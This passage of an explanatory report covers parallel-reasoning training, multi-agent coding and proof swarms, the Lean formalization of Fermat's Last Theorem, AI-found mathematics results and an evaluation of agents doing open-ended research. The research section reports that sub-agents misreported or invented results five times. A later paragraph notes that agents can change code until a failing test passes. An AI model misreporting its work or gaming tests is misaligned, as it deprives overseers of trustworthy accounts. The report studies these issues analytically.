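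If six of the eight answers are right, every set of four contains at least one right answer, so all advantages are zero. Ordinary training would keep pushing the model towards its most common solution, but training with the pass@k reward stops doing so once a few attempts reliably include a right answer. This preserves less common approaches for harder problems.

Aggarwal and colleagues tested the training on Qwen3-4B-Base with four competition sets. After three rounds of merging, ParaGator averaged 34.0%. Training only the merging step on prepared candidates gave 31.5%, and ordinary training without any merging practice gave 28.1%. Training both steps with pass@1 for each gave only 27.5%, so the pass@k reward seems to matter more than joint training by itself. With the stronger Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, ParaGator did best on competition mathematics, but joint training with pass@1 scored slightly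 higher on a test of university-level science and mathematics, at 58.7% to 58.1%.

Aggarwal and colleagues rewarded pass@k because of an earlier experiment with two 4-billion-parameter models that had no special training in merging. The models' accuracy never exceeded their initial pass@4, however many rounds of merging they went through. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that a model cannot build a right answer from wrong ones, but their later results weaken this claim. The model trained only on merging reached 31.5% after three rounds, although its initial pass@4 was 27.4%. Repeated rounds may have drawn on more than four of the original answers, or the model may have solved some problems afresh while merging. In the OPE experiments, the summary also scored slightly higher than the share of questions with any right path, but a separately trained model wrote it.

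### Small models and commercial systems

All the training results above come from models with 4 or 8 billion parameters, mostly on competition mathematics. These models had a lot of room to improve, and a method that adds three points to a model with 20% accuracy may add nothing to one that already solves nearly every problem in the test. Aggarwal and colleagues found that merging several answers helped Kimi-K2-Thinking, a much larger open model, but they did not apply their training to that model.

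Companies have given outsiders little to compare with these experiments. Several of the open projects cite Gemini Deep Think's olympiad result as their motivation, and Google credited that result partly to parallel thinking. "Parallel thinking" can mean anything from voting over complete answers to a model that learned when to branch, so customers can't tell from the term how many paths a system runs or how it merges them. OpenAI's o1 results with repeated sampling show what extra attempts can add in a test, but they don't show how a paid mode works.

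Customers can still find out whether such a mode is worth its price by comparing it with the same company's ordinary model on their own tasks. The comparison is fair if they spend the same amount on both, running the ordinary model several times and choosing its answer by a vote or a check.

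## Dividing a project among many agents

The branches of one answer have to fit in a single context window, so a project with thousands of parts needs separate agents. Each agent needs information about what the others are doing, and some of the first large attempts handled this badly.

### From one project to many tasks

The first step is to split the project into parts that one agent can finish and a test can check. Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, does this. Planner agents split the goal, then split the pieces again until each is small enough for a worker agent. Workers never plan, and planners never write code, so details don't fill up the planners' context. Lin suspects that the system gains more from saving context this way than from running agents in parallel.

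If two planners need the same component and are unaware of each other, both will design it. To prevent this, Cursor's planners settle design questions themselves before they delegate, and no two branches of the plan may decide the same question. If planners still contradict each other, another agent merges their design documents. Code that depends on a design decision references the document, so that code gets corrected too.

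Next, the system records which parts depend on which, usually as a directed acyclic graph. This is a diagram of parts joined by arrows, in which no chain of arrows leads back to its start. If the graph is in a shared store, an agent can look up which parts are ready for work without reading the project's history.

An agent then claims a ready part, or an orchestrator assigns it. Two agents may try to claim the same part at once, so the record of claims belongs in a database, which can accept one claim and refuse the other.

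Each agent also needs its own workspace. Martin (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that Anthropic had to stop or restart more than half of its runs with 100 agents on one shared machine because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processor time. For a team of 1,000, Anthropic gave each agent a small virtual machine and its own Git branch, a separate line of changes to the project's files.

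Finished work should pass a test before it joins the shared version. When two agents had changed the same lines, Cursor's workers were bad at reconciling the changes and tended to overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own, so Cursor now gives every conflict to an agent that wrote neither version. Cursor also uses several kinds of reviewer, some of which see a worker's whole trajectory and others only the resulting code. No kind caught everything, but they caught different mistakes, and reviewing took much less computation than the work itself.

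Some parts will fail. An agent that gives up on a part should leave a note of what it tried. The orchestrator can then reassign the part, split it further, or postpone it until other results make it easier.

### Who hands out the work

In the most centralized design, one agent assigns all the tasks. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek published such a design in October 2026. Global Times reports that a Router communicates with the user, maintains the shared context and assigns tasks to Workers, which carry them out independently and report back. A Watchdog outside the agents monitors the system. DeepSeek wants to save the user's attention, since its team estimates that one person can track only three to five agent sessions at a time. The company has released a research prototype and lists communication between agents and growing workloads among the unsolved problems.

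A central orchestrator can see the whole plan, but its context window limits how many helpers it can manage. If 999 helpers each sent it a 500-token report every hour, it would have to read about 500,000 tokens an hour, enough to fill many current context windows.

A shared task board keeps the plan outside any agent's context. Agents choose from the open tasks and post their results, and the board remains available if one of them crashes. This approach works only if the tasks are well defined, because no single agent is responsible for noticing that a task makes no sense.

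Loosely coupled agents also look for tasks themselves. Axiom Math, a startup, used a fairly loose arrangement of agents to translate the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry and related fields, into computer-checkable code. The text has about 7,654 pages and the code about 16 million lines. In Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, an Axiom employee explains that the company imposed some hierarchy, but that agents found their own tasks and identified what they could do in parallel. The Stacks Project probably suits this approach well because human editors had already divided it into numbered results that refer to one another.

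Agents that run in parallel don't always divide the work. On October 16, 2026, OpenAI began offering a GPT-6 Pro feature that sends one request to several agents at once. Each agent works on the request and the user can review the completed results, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Begins Rolling Out Parallel Agents to Eligible ChatGPT Pro Users* (2026). As described, the feature is more like sampling several answers than like a team with an orchestrator.

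#### Training an orchestrator

A model can also learn to divide work. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, trained an orchestrator to run a swarm of sub-agents, according to its 2026 technical report on the Kimi K2.5 model. Reinforcement learning changed only the orchestrator, while the sub-agents ran on a fixed version of the model. This made credit assignment easier, because any improvement in results had to come from better orchestration.

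Rewarding only the final result doesn't work well at the start. A model that has rarely delegated tends to do everything itself, and it then has no successful examples of delegation to learn from. Moonshot added two bonuses:

R = r_result + λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish

The first bonus, r_parallel, rewards the orchestrator for starting sub-agents. By itself, it could teach the model to start many agents that do nothing useful, so r_finish rewards the share of assigned subtasks that the sub-agents complete. Moonshot reduced the weights on both bonuses, λ₁ and λ₂, to zero during training, after which the reward depended only on the result.

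Moonshot also measured the length of a run in critical steps, counting the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent at each stage. Suppose the orchestrator takes 2 steps and starts four sub-agents, which take 10, 12, 15 and 40 steps. The stage has 79 steps in total but 42 critical steps. Dividing the same work evenly would reduce the critical steps to 22. An orchestrator with a limited number of critical steps benefits from dividing work evenly, and gains nothing by starting extra agents if one of them still has most of the work.

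### Eleven days on Fermat's Last Theorem

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995, in 129 pages. Formalizing a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. Mathematicians leave out steps that their readers can fill in, but Lean needs all of them, as well as every earlier result that the proof relies on.

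Anthropic's first attempts to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem failed. The agents had some early success but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They also duplicated each other's work, according to *Prove2Me* (2026) by DAPLab, the Columbia University lab behind the platform that solved the problem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes the later run, in which Claude worked largely by itself for 11 days in August. About 7% of the final proof, not counting generated boilerplate, came from the failed attempts.

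Prove2Me stores the project as a graph of theorem statements. An agent that can't prove a statement directly can split it into smaller ones and prove that the original follows from them. Other agents can then prove the smaller statements without waiting for one another, because a Lean proof can use a theorem's statement before anyone has proved it. Each statement is in a separate file from its proof, which speeds up checking. Each also has a description in ordinary language so that agents can find and reuse it.

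Dozens of agents wrote about 6 billion output tokens and proved 30,300 theorems, of which the final proof uses about 29,500. That comes to

6,000,000,000 / 30,300 ≈ 198,000

tokens per theorem, or about 203,000 per theorem used. These averages cover everything the agents wrote during the run, including abandoned proofs and reviews of each other's statements. The theorems also vary greatly in size, and their proofs contain about 533,000 smaller lemmas, or 18 per theorem. The finished proof has about 10.5 million lines without boilerplate, so the agents wrote nearly 600 tokens for every line they kept. A line of code rarely has more than a few dozen tokens, which means that only a small part of the output ended up in the proof.

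People wrote no mathematics during the run, and no Lean except the one-line statement of the goal. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who led the attempt, occasionally set priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish Mazur's theorem soon. But the agents built on a lot of existing human work. They followed a published simplification of Wiles's proof, used Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics, and adapted 106 files from two earlier formalization projects. People also moved the project to Prove2Me when the first attempts failed.

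The agents often badly overestimated how long a part would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem, and they finished it that evening. On the tenth day, an agent needed 2 hours and 16 minutes for a step that another had expected to take weeks. Claude chose most of the published excerpts behind these examples, so the examples may be unusually dramatic. Even so, an orchestrator should be cautious about abandoning a part because of an agent's estimate.

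Proving each theorem in isolation kept agents from interfering with each other but also caused duplication. According to an assessment that Claude wrote after the run and Anthropic published, about a fifth of all lines in the proof files are exact copies of text elsewhere in the project. More than 300 files repeat the same basic lemma.

### What the proof checker guarantees

Prove2Me marked the final theorem as proved at about 10 p.m. on August 17. By then, Lean had accepted a proof of every theorem in the graph, with each proof assuming that the theorems below it were true. The platform had checked the theorems one at a time, so it could have missed an error in how they fitted together.

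Anthropic's team therefore recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform the next morning, and built them as a single project a day later. The build would have failed if any proof had contained a placeholder, or if the theorem had depended on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. A separate tool confirmed that the agents had proved the intended theorem. This check is essential because Lean can verify that a proof is valid, but not that it proves the intended statement.

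The statement of the final theorem leaves little room for doubt, since it concerns only whole numbers and powers. The intermediate results need more care, because the project's theorems named after Ribet, Mazur and others are restricted versions that cover only the cases needed here. A mathematician who wanted to use the general theorems would still have to formalize them.

The checker could also be faulty. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* (2026) mentions that a bug in Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs, briefly caused it to accept a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in the summer of 2026. Anthropic reduced this risk by running a second, independently written checker, which accepted the whole proof.

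None of these checks show that people can understand or maintain the code. When Anthropic moved the project to a newer version of Lean, 5,672 of the proof files, or 19%, needed individual repair. Producing a valid proof is a much narrower goal than building a useful mathematical library, and most software projects have no tool as strict as Lean even to check that their code is correct.

### The same theorem with 1,000 agents

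In November 2026, Anthropic described a second run, in which one lead agent and 999 helpers reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours. The prompt contained instructions for the lead to split the problem and assign the parts, but none on how to organize the team.

| | August run | Later run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
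| Model | Internal model similar to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Coordination | Prove2Me | Git and a general-purpose database |
| Project-specific starting material | Statement of the theorem | 60 statements, their definitions and 47 proved lemmas |
| Direction by a researcher | Occasional | None |
| Length of the proof | 13 million lines of Lean | About one-seventh of that |

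In the first ten minutes, the lead set up five database tables for assignments, plans, notes, subtasks and finished work, according to iXBT's *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026). It then assigned 16 or 17 helpers to each of the 60 statements. After about 27 minutes, the team had proved three. The lead postponed 47 that the helpers considered too hard for the time available and moved nearly everyone to the other ten. Work on those ten took about 70 minutes.

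When the team returned to the harder statements, helpers gradually began to create subtasks and claim them without waiting for the lead. The team had moved from a central orchestrator to something much closer to a shared task board. This suggests that the August run succeeded because it had a reliable shared record of open work, and that the record didn't have to be a platform built for mathematics. But the newer model may have needed less help from such a platform, so the older one might not have managed with a plain database.

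The second run's output tokens would also have cost less, at about $80,000 compared with about $300,000 for the first. These estimates use the prices in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which are $40 per million output tokens for that model and $50 for Fable 5.1. They exclude input tokens, so the full cost of each run would be higher.

### Amdahl's law and the longest chain

The speed-up formula for parallel blocks in the previous section is a form of Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. For a team, f is the share of the work that can run in parallel, and the number of agents, N, replaces the number of paths:

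1 / (1 − f + f/N)

If a project takes one agent 1,000 hours and 20 of those hours can't be shared, f is 0.98. Fifty agents would need 20 + 980/50 hours, or about 40, and a thousand agents would need about 21. The larger team has twenty times as many agents but is less than twice as fast. No team can finish in under 20 hours.

The law treats all the parallel work as if it could start at once. In a real project, one task often has to wait for another, so it's more useful to look for the longest chain of dependent steps, also called the critical path. If W is the total work and C is the time needed for this chain, the project takes at least as long as the larger of

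W/N and C

If a project takes 1,000 hours of work and its longest chain of dependent tasks takes 20 hours, splitting the work evenly among 50 agents gives each of them 20 hours, the same as the longest chain. Adding more agents can't reduce the minimum completion time below 20 hours, although in practice it may help a badly scheduled team get closer to that minimum.

In the 1,000-agent run, the longest chain probably went through the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, a deep result that Wiles's proof relies on. One agent had estimated the chance of finishing it at under 1%. Once nearly everything else was done, the lead assigned about 750 helpers to it, and they split it into 2,418 subtasks, nested up to ten levels deep. They proved it after 28.4 hours, iXBT reports, and Lean confirmed the final theorem 18 minutes later.

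Lean lets an agent use a statement before anyone has proved it, so the agents didn't have to finish the proofs at one of the ten levels before working on the level above. But they did have to find the right statements one level at a time, because nobody can work on the tenth level until somebody has tried the ninth and discovered what it requires. If a statement turns out to be false, the agents have to replace it and revise the proofs that used it. This could be quick in the August run, where one branch of the proof was complete less than three hours after an agent found a false statement in it.

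The lead started with the statements that looked easiest. This may have delayed the end of the run, because the longest chain should start first when it can be identified in advance. But the lead couldn't have predicted which statement would take longest, and the team could build on the easy results.

The second run was about nine times as fast as the first. A factor of three came from using only a third as many output tokens. The other factor of three came from producing them faster, at about 70 million tokens an hour instead of about 23 million. If "dozens" of agents meant 50, the second team was twenty times as large but produced tokens only three times as fast. Agents in the larger team may have spent more time waiting for work or for Lean to check their proofs.

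Even the threefold rise in speed can't be attributed to team size alone, because the model and harness also changed, and the second team started with a list of milestones that the first had to find for itself. A better model may choose shorter proofs and split problems more sensibly. A test of team size would use the same model, harness and starting material with, say, 50, 200 and 1,000 agents, and repeat each run several times.

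### One agent or many at the same budget

A team of agents usually uses more tokens than a single agent, so it may score higher only because of the extra tokens. Glasp's *Agents as Teammates* cites an Anthropic result in which a multi-agent research system beat a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on internal tests. We can't tell from that figure alone how much of the gain came from dividing the work and how much from extra computation.

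*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on four benchmarks, using the same tools, prompts and token budgets. On a financial analysis test, where agents can research separate questions, a team with a central orchestrator scored about 81% higher than a single agent. On a planning test set in Minecraft, where each action changes what is possible next, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. Teams also tended to help less on tasks where a single agent was already fairly successful.

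These were models from 2025, and the ones that now lead large teams may coordinate better. The pattern still makes sense, because coordination uses tokens that could go to the task. If ten agents each read the same 50,000-token project description, the team has used half a million tokens before any of them starts work. When the steps of a task depend closely on one another, the agents also have to keep each other informed, and every summary they exchange can leave out something important.

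The clearest evidence that poor coordination hurts results comes from Cursor. It had an old and a new version of its agent swarm rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, without the source code or internet access. Both versions used the same models and had the same time limit. After four hours, the new swarm passed between 73% and 85% of a hidden test suite, depending on the models, while the old one passed between 11% and 77%.

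With the Grok 4.5 model, the old swarm made 68,000 changes to the code in about two hours, roughly 70 times the new swarm's pace. It also produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts, and Cursor had to pause it. One file accounted for 7,771 of those conflicts, involving 1,173 agents. The new swarm had fewer than a thousand conflicts in four hours. The old swarm had also built three separate packages for SQL, the database query language. Counting changes or active agents would have made the failing swarm look far more productive than the successful one.

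The number of agents is also a poor guide to cost. A swarm with GPT-5.5 in every role cost $10,565, while one with Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker cost $1,339. Both eventually passed the whole test suite. The workers cost $9,373 in the first swarm and $411 in the second. Cursor sells access to its own model, so it has an interest in this result, but the saving is large enough that other developers have good reason to try using a cheaper model for the workers.

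Cursor compared swarms only with other swarms, so the experiment doesn't show whether a single agent could have done the job. A developer considering a team can test this on a smaller project by giving one agent the team's entire token budget, with compaction when its context fills up, and running the same tests on its output and the team's. If the single agent does as well, the remaining reason to use a team is to finish sooner.

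## What long and parallel runs have achieved

The best-documented successes of long and parallel runs come from mathematics, where outsiders can check a proof without trusting the company that produced it. Agents have also finished large software projects in days, and there are a few early results in science. But agents did poorly on open-ended research questions, even with plenty of money left to spend.

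### The unit distance conjecture

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had disproved a conjecture by Erdős about a problem he posed in 1946. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among n points in the plane. A suitably scaled square grid gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The exponent approaches 1 as n grows, so the count rises only slightly faster than n. Erdős believed that no arrangement could do much better, but for infinitely many n, there are arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero.

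Mathematicians can treat the points of the grid as Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Many Gaussian integers can lie at the same distance from zero. Adding any one of them to a grid point shifts it by that distance, so each one gives a pair of points that distance apart for nearly every point in the grid. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with a series of ever larger number systems, in which the number of such shifts grows as a fixed power of the number of points.

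Will Sawin of Princeton has since shown that δ can be 0.014. At that value, n^(1+δ) doesn't reach 2n until n is about 3 × 10²¹, so a computer could not confirm the result by counting pairs, and mathematicians had to read the proof. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine of them published a simplified version that they had checked.

People contributed little to the original proof. OpenAI was testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems, and the model had no special mathematical training or harness for searching through proof strategies. According to Alon and colleagues, the model produced the mathematics in one shot, and people then improved the write-up with Codex. OpenAI designed the model for very long runs, but its announcement of the proof doesn't give the run's length or cost.

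Two of the nine mathematicians, Thomas Bloom and Timothy Gowers, were less shaken by a counterexample than they would have been by a proof of the conjecture. Bloom explains that people had missed it because finding it required spending a long time on the problem, trying seriously to disprove what Erdős believed, persisting with other number systems, and knowing the relevant number theory. He credits the model with exceptional patience and a very wide knowledge of technique. Gowers suspects that an expert would have needed only a few hints to find the argument, but he would still have recommended it to a leading mathematics journal without hesitation.

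### OpenAI's larger collections

In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented a selection of ten results on long-standing problems. OpenAI said the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at the prices of its Sol model, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. If that is the total for all ten, it comes to about $200 each. People prepared the manuscripts with the help of the model that found the solutions.

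A much larger release of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model followed on October 6. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families, each with a main result and sometimes companion arguments or alternative proofs. Most came from one fixed procedure. The exceptions include a result on the Riemann zeta function, and people edited the write-up of that result for readability.

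OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result used as much computation as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. This comparison doesn't show how long the model worked or whether it followed several lines of reasoning at once.

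About 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each family has one main result, that is about 156 results with a computer-checked proof and 216 without. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be right or repairable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

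The first errors came to light within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on October 7 and revised 14 more. One of the withdrawn manuscripts had a wrong sign, and the other two depended on that manuscript. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the errors, while Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts.

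A correct proof may be of little use if nobody can follow it. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, and another mathematician reported that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the texts he looked at had better citations of other people's work.

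In September, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. OpenAI said the work took about 88 hours, plus 17 hours to formalize and verify it, according to Mint. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the same problem, accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas, which OpenAI denies. A proof checker can't settle that dispute because it has no information about where an idea came from.

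### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Alpöge, who works at the company, announced that he believes he and Claude have proved the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture would strictly limit how unevenly the prime numbers are spread. In his four-page note, he also claims to have proved the broader Generalized Riemann Hypothesis.

Alpöge worked on this with Claude over six weeks, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*, so it wasn't a single unattended run. He started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. One of its techniques doesn't work for whole numbers, and he says he replaced it with a long chain of transformations, while Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits that his own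 description of them "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. The note doesn't name the version of Claude.

Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, about 17 million lines long, because the machine-written draft in ordinary language was more than 250,000 pages. The next day, two independent groups announced that they had "full confidence" in the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. Sutherland ran the check on his own computer and had seen at least three other successful checks, according to Eisenstadt and Metz's *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard put his confidence at 98 or 99%.

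The proof is therefore very likely correct, although formal recognition will take years. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution but requires publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, as International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains. People also have to understand the argument. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the code to 76,000 lines, according to thezvi. At 50 lines to a page, that is about 1,500 pages, which a group of specialists could realistically read.

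### Software and biology

The clearest large success in software is the 11-day port of Bun, in which Sumner directed about 50 workflows covering 535,496 lines of code. A port suits long parallel work because agents can use the old program as a reference for what the new one should do. A new operating system, such as the prototype attributed to Claude Fable 5.2, has no such reference unless its builders write one. A prototype can also work well in a demonstration long before it is reliable enough for daily use.

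OpenAI's long-running model had a smaller but well-supported success in machine learning. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI's model developed a new schedule for reducing the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model being trained. OpenAI reports a significant improvement from the schedule. Six later record submissions cite this work, and together they cut the count from 3,030 steps to 2,890. These submissions are better evidence than OpenAI's own account, because other participants had to get the method to work themselves.

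OpenAI had thousands of agents analyze data from millions of mouse brain cells to study a disease resembling Parkinson's. They took 32 minutes, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease*, which describes the findings as possible clues about neurodegenerative disease. The run was short but highly parallel, adding up to hundreds of hours of machine work or more. It shows that agents can analyze a large data set quickly. Testing whether the clues are right requires laboratory experiments, which take far longer and which more agents can't replace.

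### Open-ended research

The most informative failure comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't have seen the answers in training or found them online. The graders also knew the questions better than ordinary reviewers, whose judgments vary. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

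One question was about the personas language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when tabular data no longer resembles the data a model was built for. For each, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, separate credits for GPUs, and full access to the internet and a virtual machine. It could start sub-agents and send drafts to AI reviewers. The agents ran in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness.

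The graders gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the data paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They found the experiments poorly justified and the writing very hard to follow. One objected that the agent had tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no such signal existed.

The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People helped by fixing a bug in the harness, extending the deadline by a day and asking for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. In five cases a sub-agent misreported or invented a result, and the orchestrator caught all five.

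The agents' main weakness was settling on an approach too early. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but chose a method after five. The data agent rejected six approaches within its first 14 hours, with about 110 hours left before the original deadline, and never tried a fundamentally different one. Both runs ended with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

Feedback didn't solve this problem. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, which made the papers more accurate but less interesting. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside AI reviewer.

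A second system, GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex with several agents, had similar trouble with the data question. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, leaving nearly 100 hours unused. Most of the money went to testing ideas, and only a few hundred dollars remained for writing the paper. However, it did use a real data set in which the data changed from one situation to another, whereas the first agent relied almost entirely on artificial changes.

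Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own answers to the same questions, and three of them were co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the study's core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They couldn't test Anthropic's stronger Fable 5 because the company had restricted the model's abilities in AI research. Still, the two papers broke the conference's page limit and failed by the agents' own standards, so biased grading is unlikely to account for the result.

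Epoch AI got a similar result in November 2026 when it tried six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it sets for employees.

### How much automatic checks explain

One explanation for these results is that long and parallel runs help most where a reliable automatic check exists. With such a check, agents can repair errors early, pick out the right attempt and build on one another's work, as they did in the Fermat formalization.

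| Case | Main check | Outcome | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | Mathematicians reading the proof | Accepted | No |
| October manuscripts | Lean for about 42% of main results | Many proofs checked, some errors in others | Partly |
| Riemann hypothesis | Lean | Passed several independent checks | Yes |
| Port of Bun | Comparison with the old program | New code replaced the old | Yes |
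| NanoGPT speedrun | Number of training steps | Later records used the method | Yes |
| Parkinson-like disease | Laboratory experiments | Possible clues | Too early to tell |
| Kirgis and colleagues, engineering | Whether the code runs | Completed | Yes |
| Kirgis and colleagues, research | Judgement of the original authors | Rejected | Yes |
| Epoch AI's work tasks | Epoch AI's standard for employees | No model met it | Yes |

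The two rows from Kirgis and colleagues are the best evidence in the table, because the same agents did both kinds of work in the same runs. The agents did well when a crash or an error message showed what was wrong, and badly when they had to judge whether an experiment was worth doing. But even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this feedback, because models have had far more practice at fixing code than at choosing research questions and might be better at it anyway.

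The unit distance proof is the clearest exception, since no automatic check is known to have guided the model. The model may have learned to reason reliably by training on problems whose answers were checked, so that it no longer needed a checker for each new proof. Or having a precise goal may be what matters most. A conjecture specifies exactly what a solution has to establish, while "write a paper worthy of NeurIPS" leaves the agent to decide what would count. Most tasks with an automatic check also have a precise goal, so the successes in the table can't show which matters more.

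The October manuscripts could help tell them apart, because all address defined problems but fewer than half of the main results have a Lean proof. OpenAI plans to add more formalizations. If nearly all of the remaining proofs turn out to be correct, the model evidently didn't need a checker to be reliable. The comparison would have to include proofs that were hard to formalize, since the easy ones will probably be formalized first.

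Experience with AI reviewers also shows that a check alone is not enough. The reviewers were right to reject the agents' drafts, but they never saw a good paper from the agents, so nobody can tell whether they would have recognised one. An agent can respond to a failing test by changing the code until it passes. If a reviewer says the evidence is too weak, the agent has to think of a better experiment, and it is easier to add a caveat instead.

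A proof checker also doesn't test whether a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had only found solutions that were already published, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reported. Checking those solutions in Lean would not have exposed the mistake.

### Selective reporting

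Most of the successes were reported by companies that chose which runs to publish. If a model could solve only one open problem in 200, it would still solve about 20 out of 4,000. That would be enough for an impressive announcement, but a reader who saw only those 20 would not know about the roughly 3,980 failures.

OpenAI's October release is better than most in this respect, because it includes the number of problems attempted. If each of the 372 families answers one problem, the published results cover about 9% of the 4,000. That isn't a success rate, since OpenAI left out results that it considered less significant, and some of the published proofs may be wrong. The cost is also uncertain. If the model spent three hours on every problem, including the ones it failed to solve, the whole exercise took

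4,000 × 3 / 372 ≈ 32

hours of ChatGPT Pro computation for each published family, more than ten times the advertised average. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the unsolved problems as well, which would let others see what kinds of question defeat the model. Several mathematicians also suspect that the model proposed some of the problems itself. A model that picks its own questions may favour ones that it can answer, and then even the 9% would say little about how it would do on a mathematician's questions.

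AI-written research papers have the same problem. Kirgis and colleagues point out that generating a paper is cheap, so a developer can submit many and mention only the acceptances. The developers of AI Scientist-v2 did disclose that they had submitted three papers to a workshop and that one had scored high enough for acceptance.

Selective reporting also weakens the argument about automatic checks. A company can point to Lean when it announces a proof, but has nothing comparable for a good strategy memo. Successes without an automatic check are therefore less likely to become public, or to convince anyone when they do. This may explain some of the apparent advantage of checkable work, though the evidence so far doesn't show how much.

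A fairer test would give one model the same budget on two sets of well-defined tasks that take people about the same amount of time, with an automatic check available for only one set. Human experts would grade both sets without knowing which set each task came from, and the testers would publish every attempt.

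## Measuring the length of task a model can finish

Before giving an agent a long task, a developer would like to know how often agents finish tasks of that length. Published successes don't show this because they leave out most of the failures. METR's time horizon comes closer to measuring it, since people and models attempt the same tasks and METR counts the failures. During 2026, the best models became too capable for those tasks to measure well, and METR added much longer ones in November.

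### From human times to a horizon

To measure the length of a task, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, and asks them to finish it as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. For example, if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the length is √(2 × 8), or four hours. When nobody has finished a task, a researcher estimates its length.

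The people and the agents generally get the same instructions and tools, and they start without knowing the project. METR therefore thinks of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code might need far less time.

Next, the model attempts every task six to eight times, within a limit on tokens and time, and each attempt either passes or fails. The suite that METR introduced in January 2026 has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. METR fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task, h the model's 50% horizon and β the steepness of the curve, the predicted chance of success is

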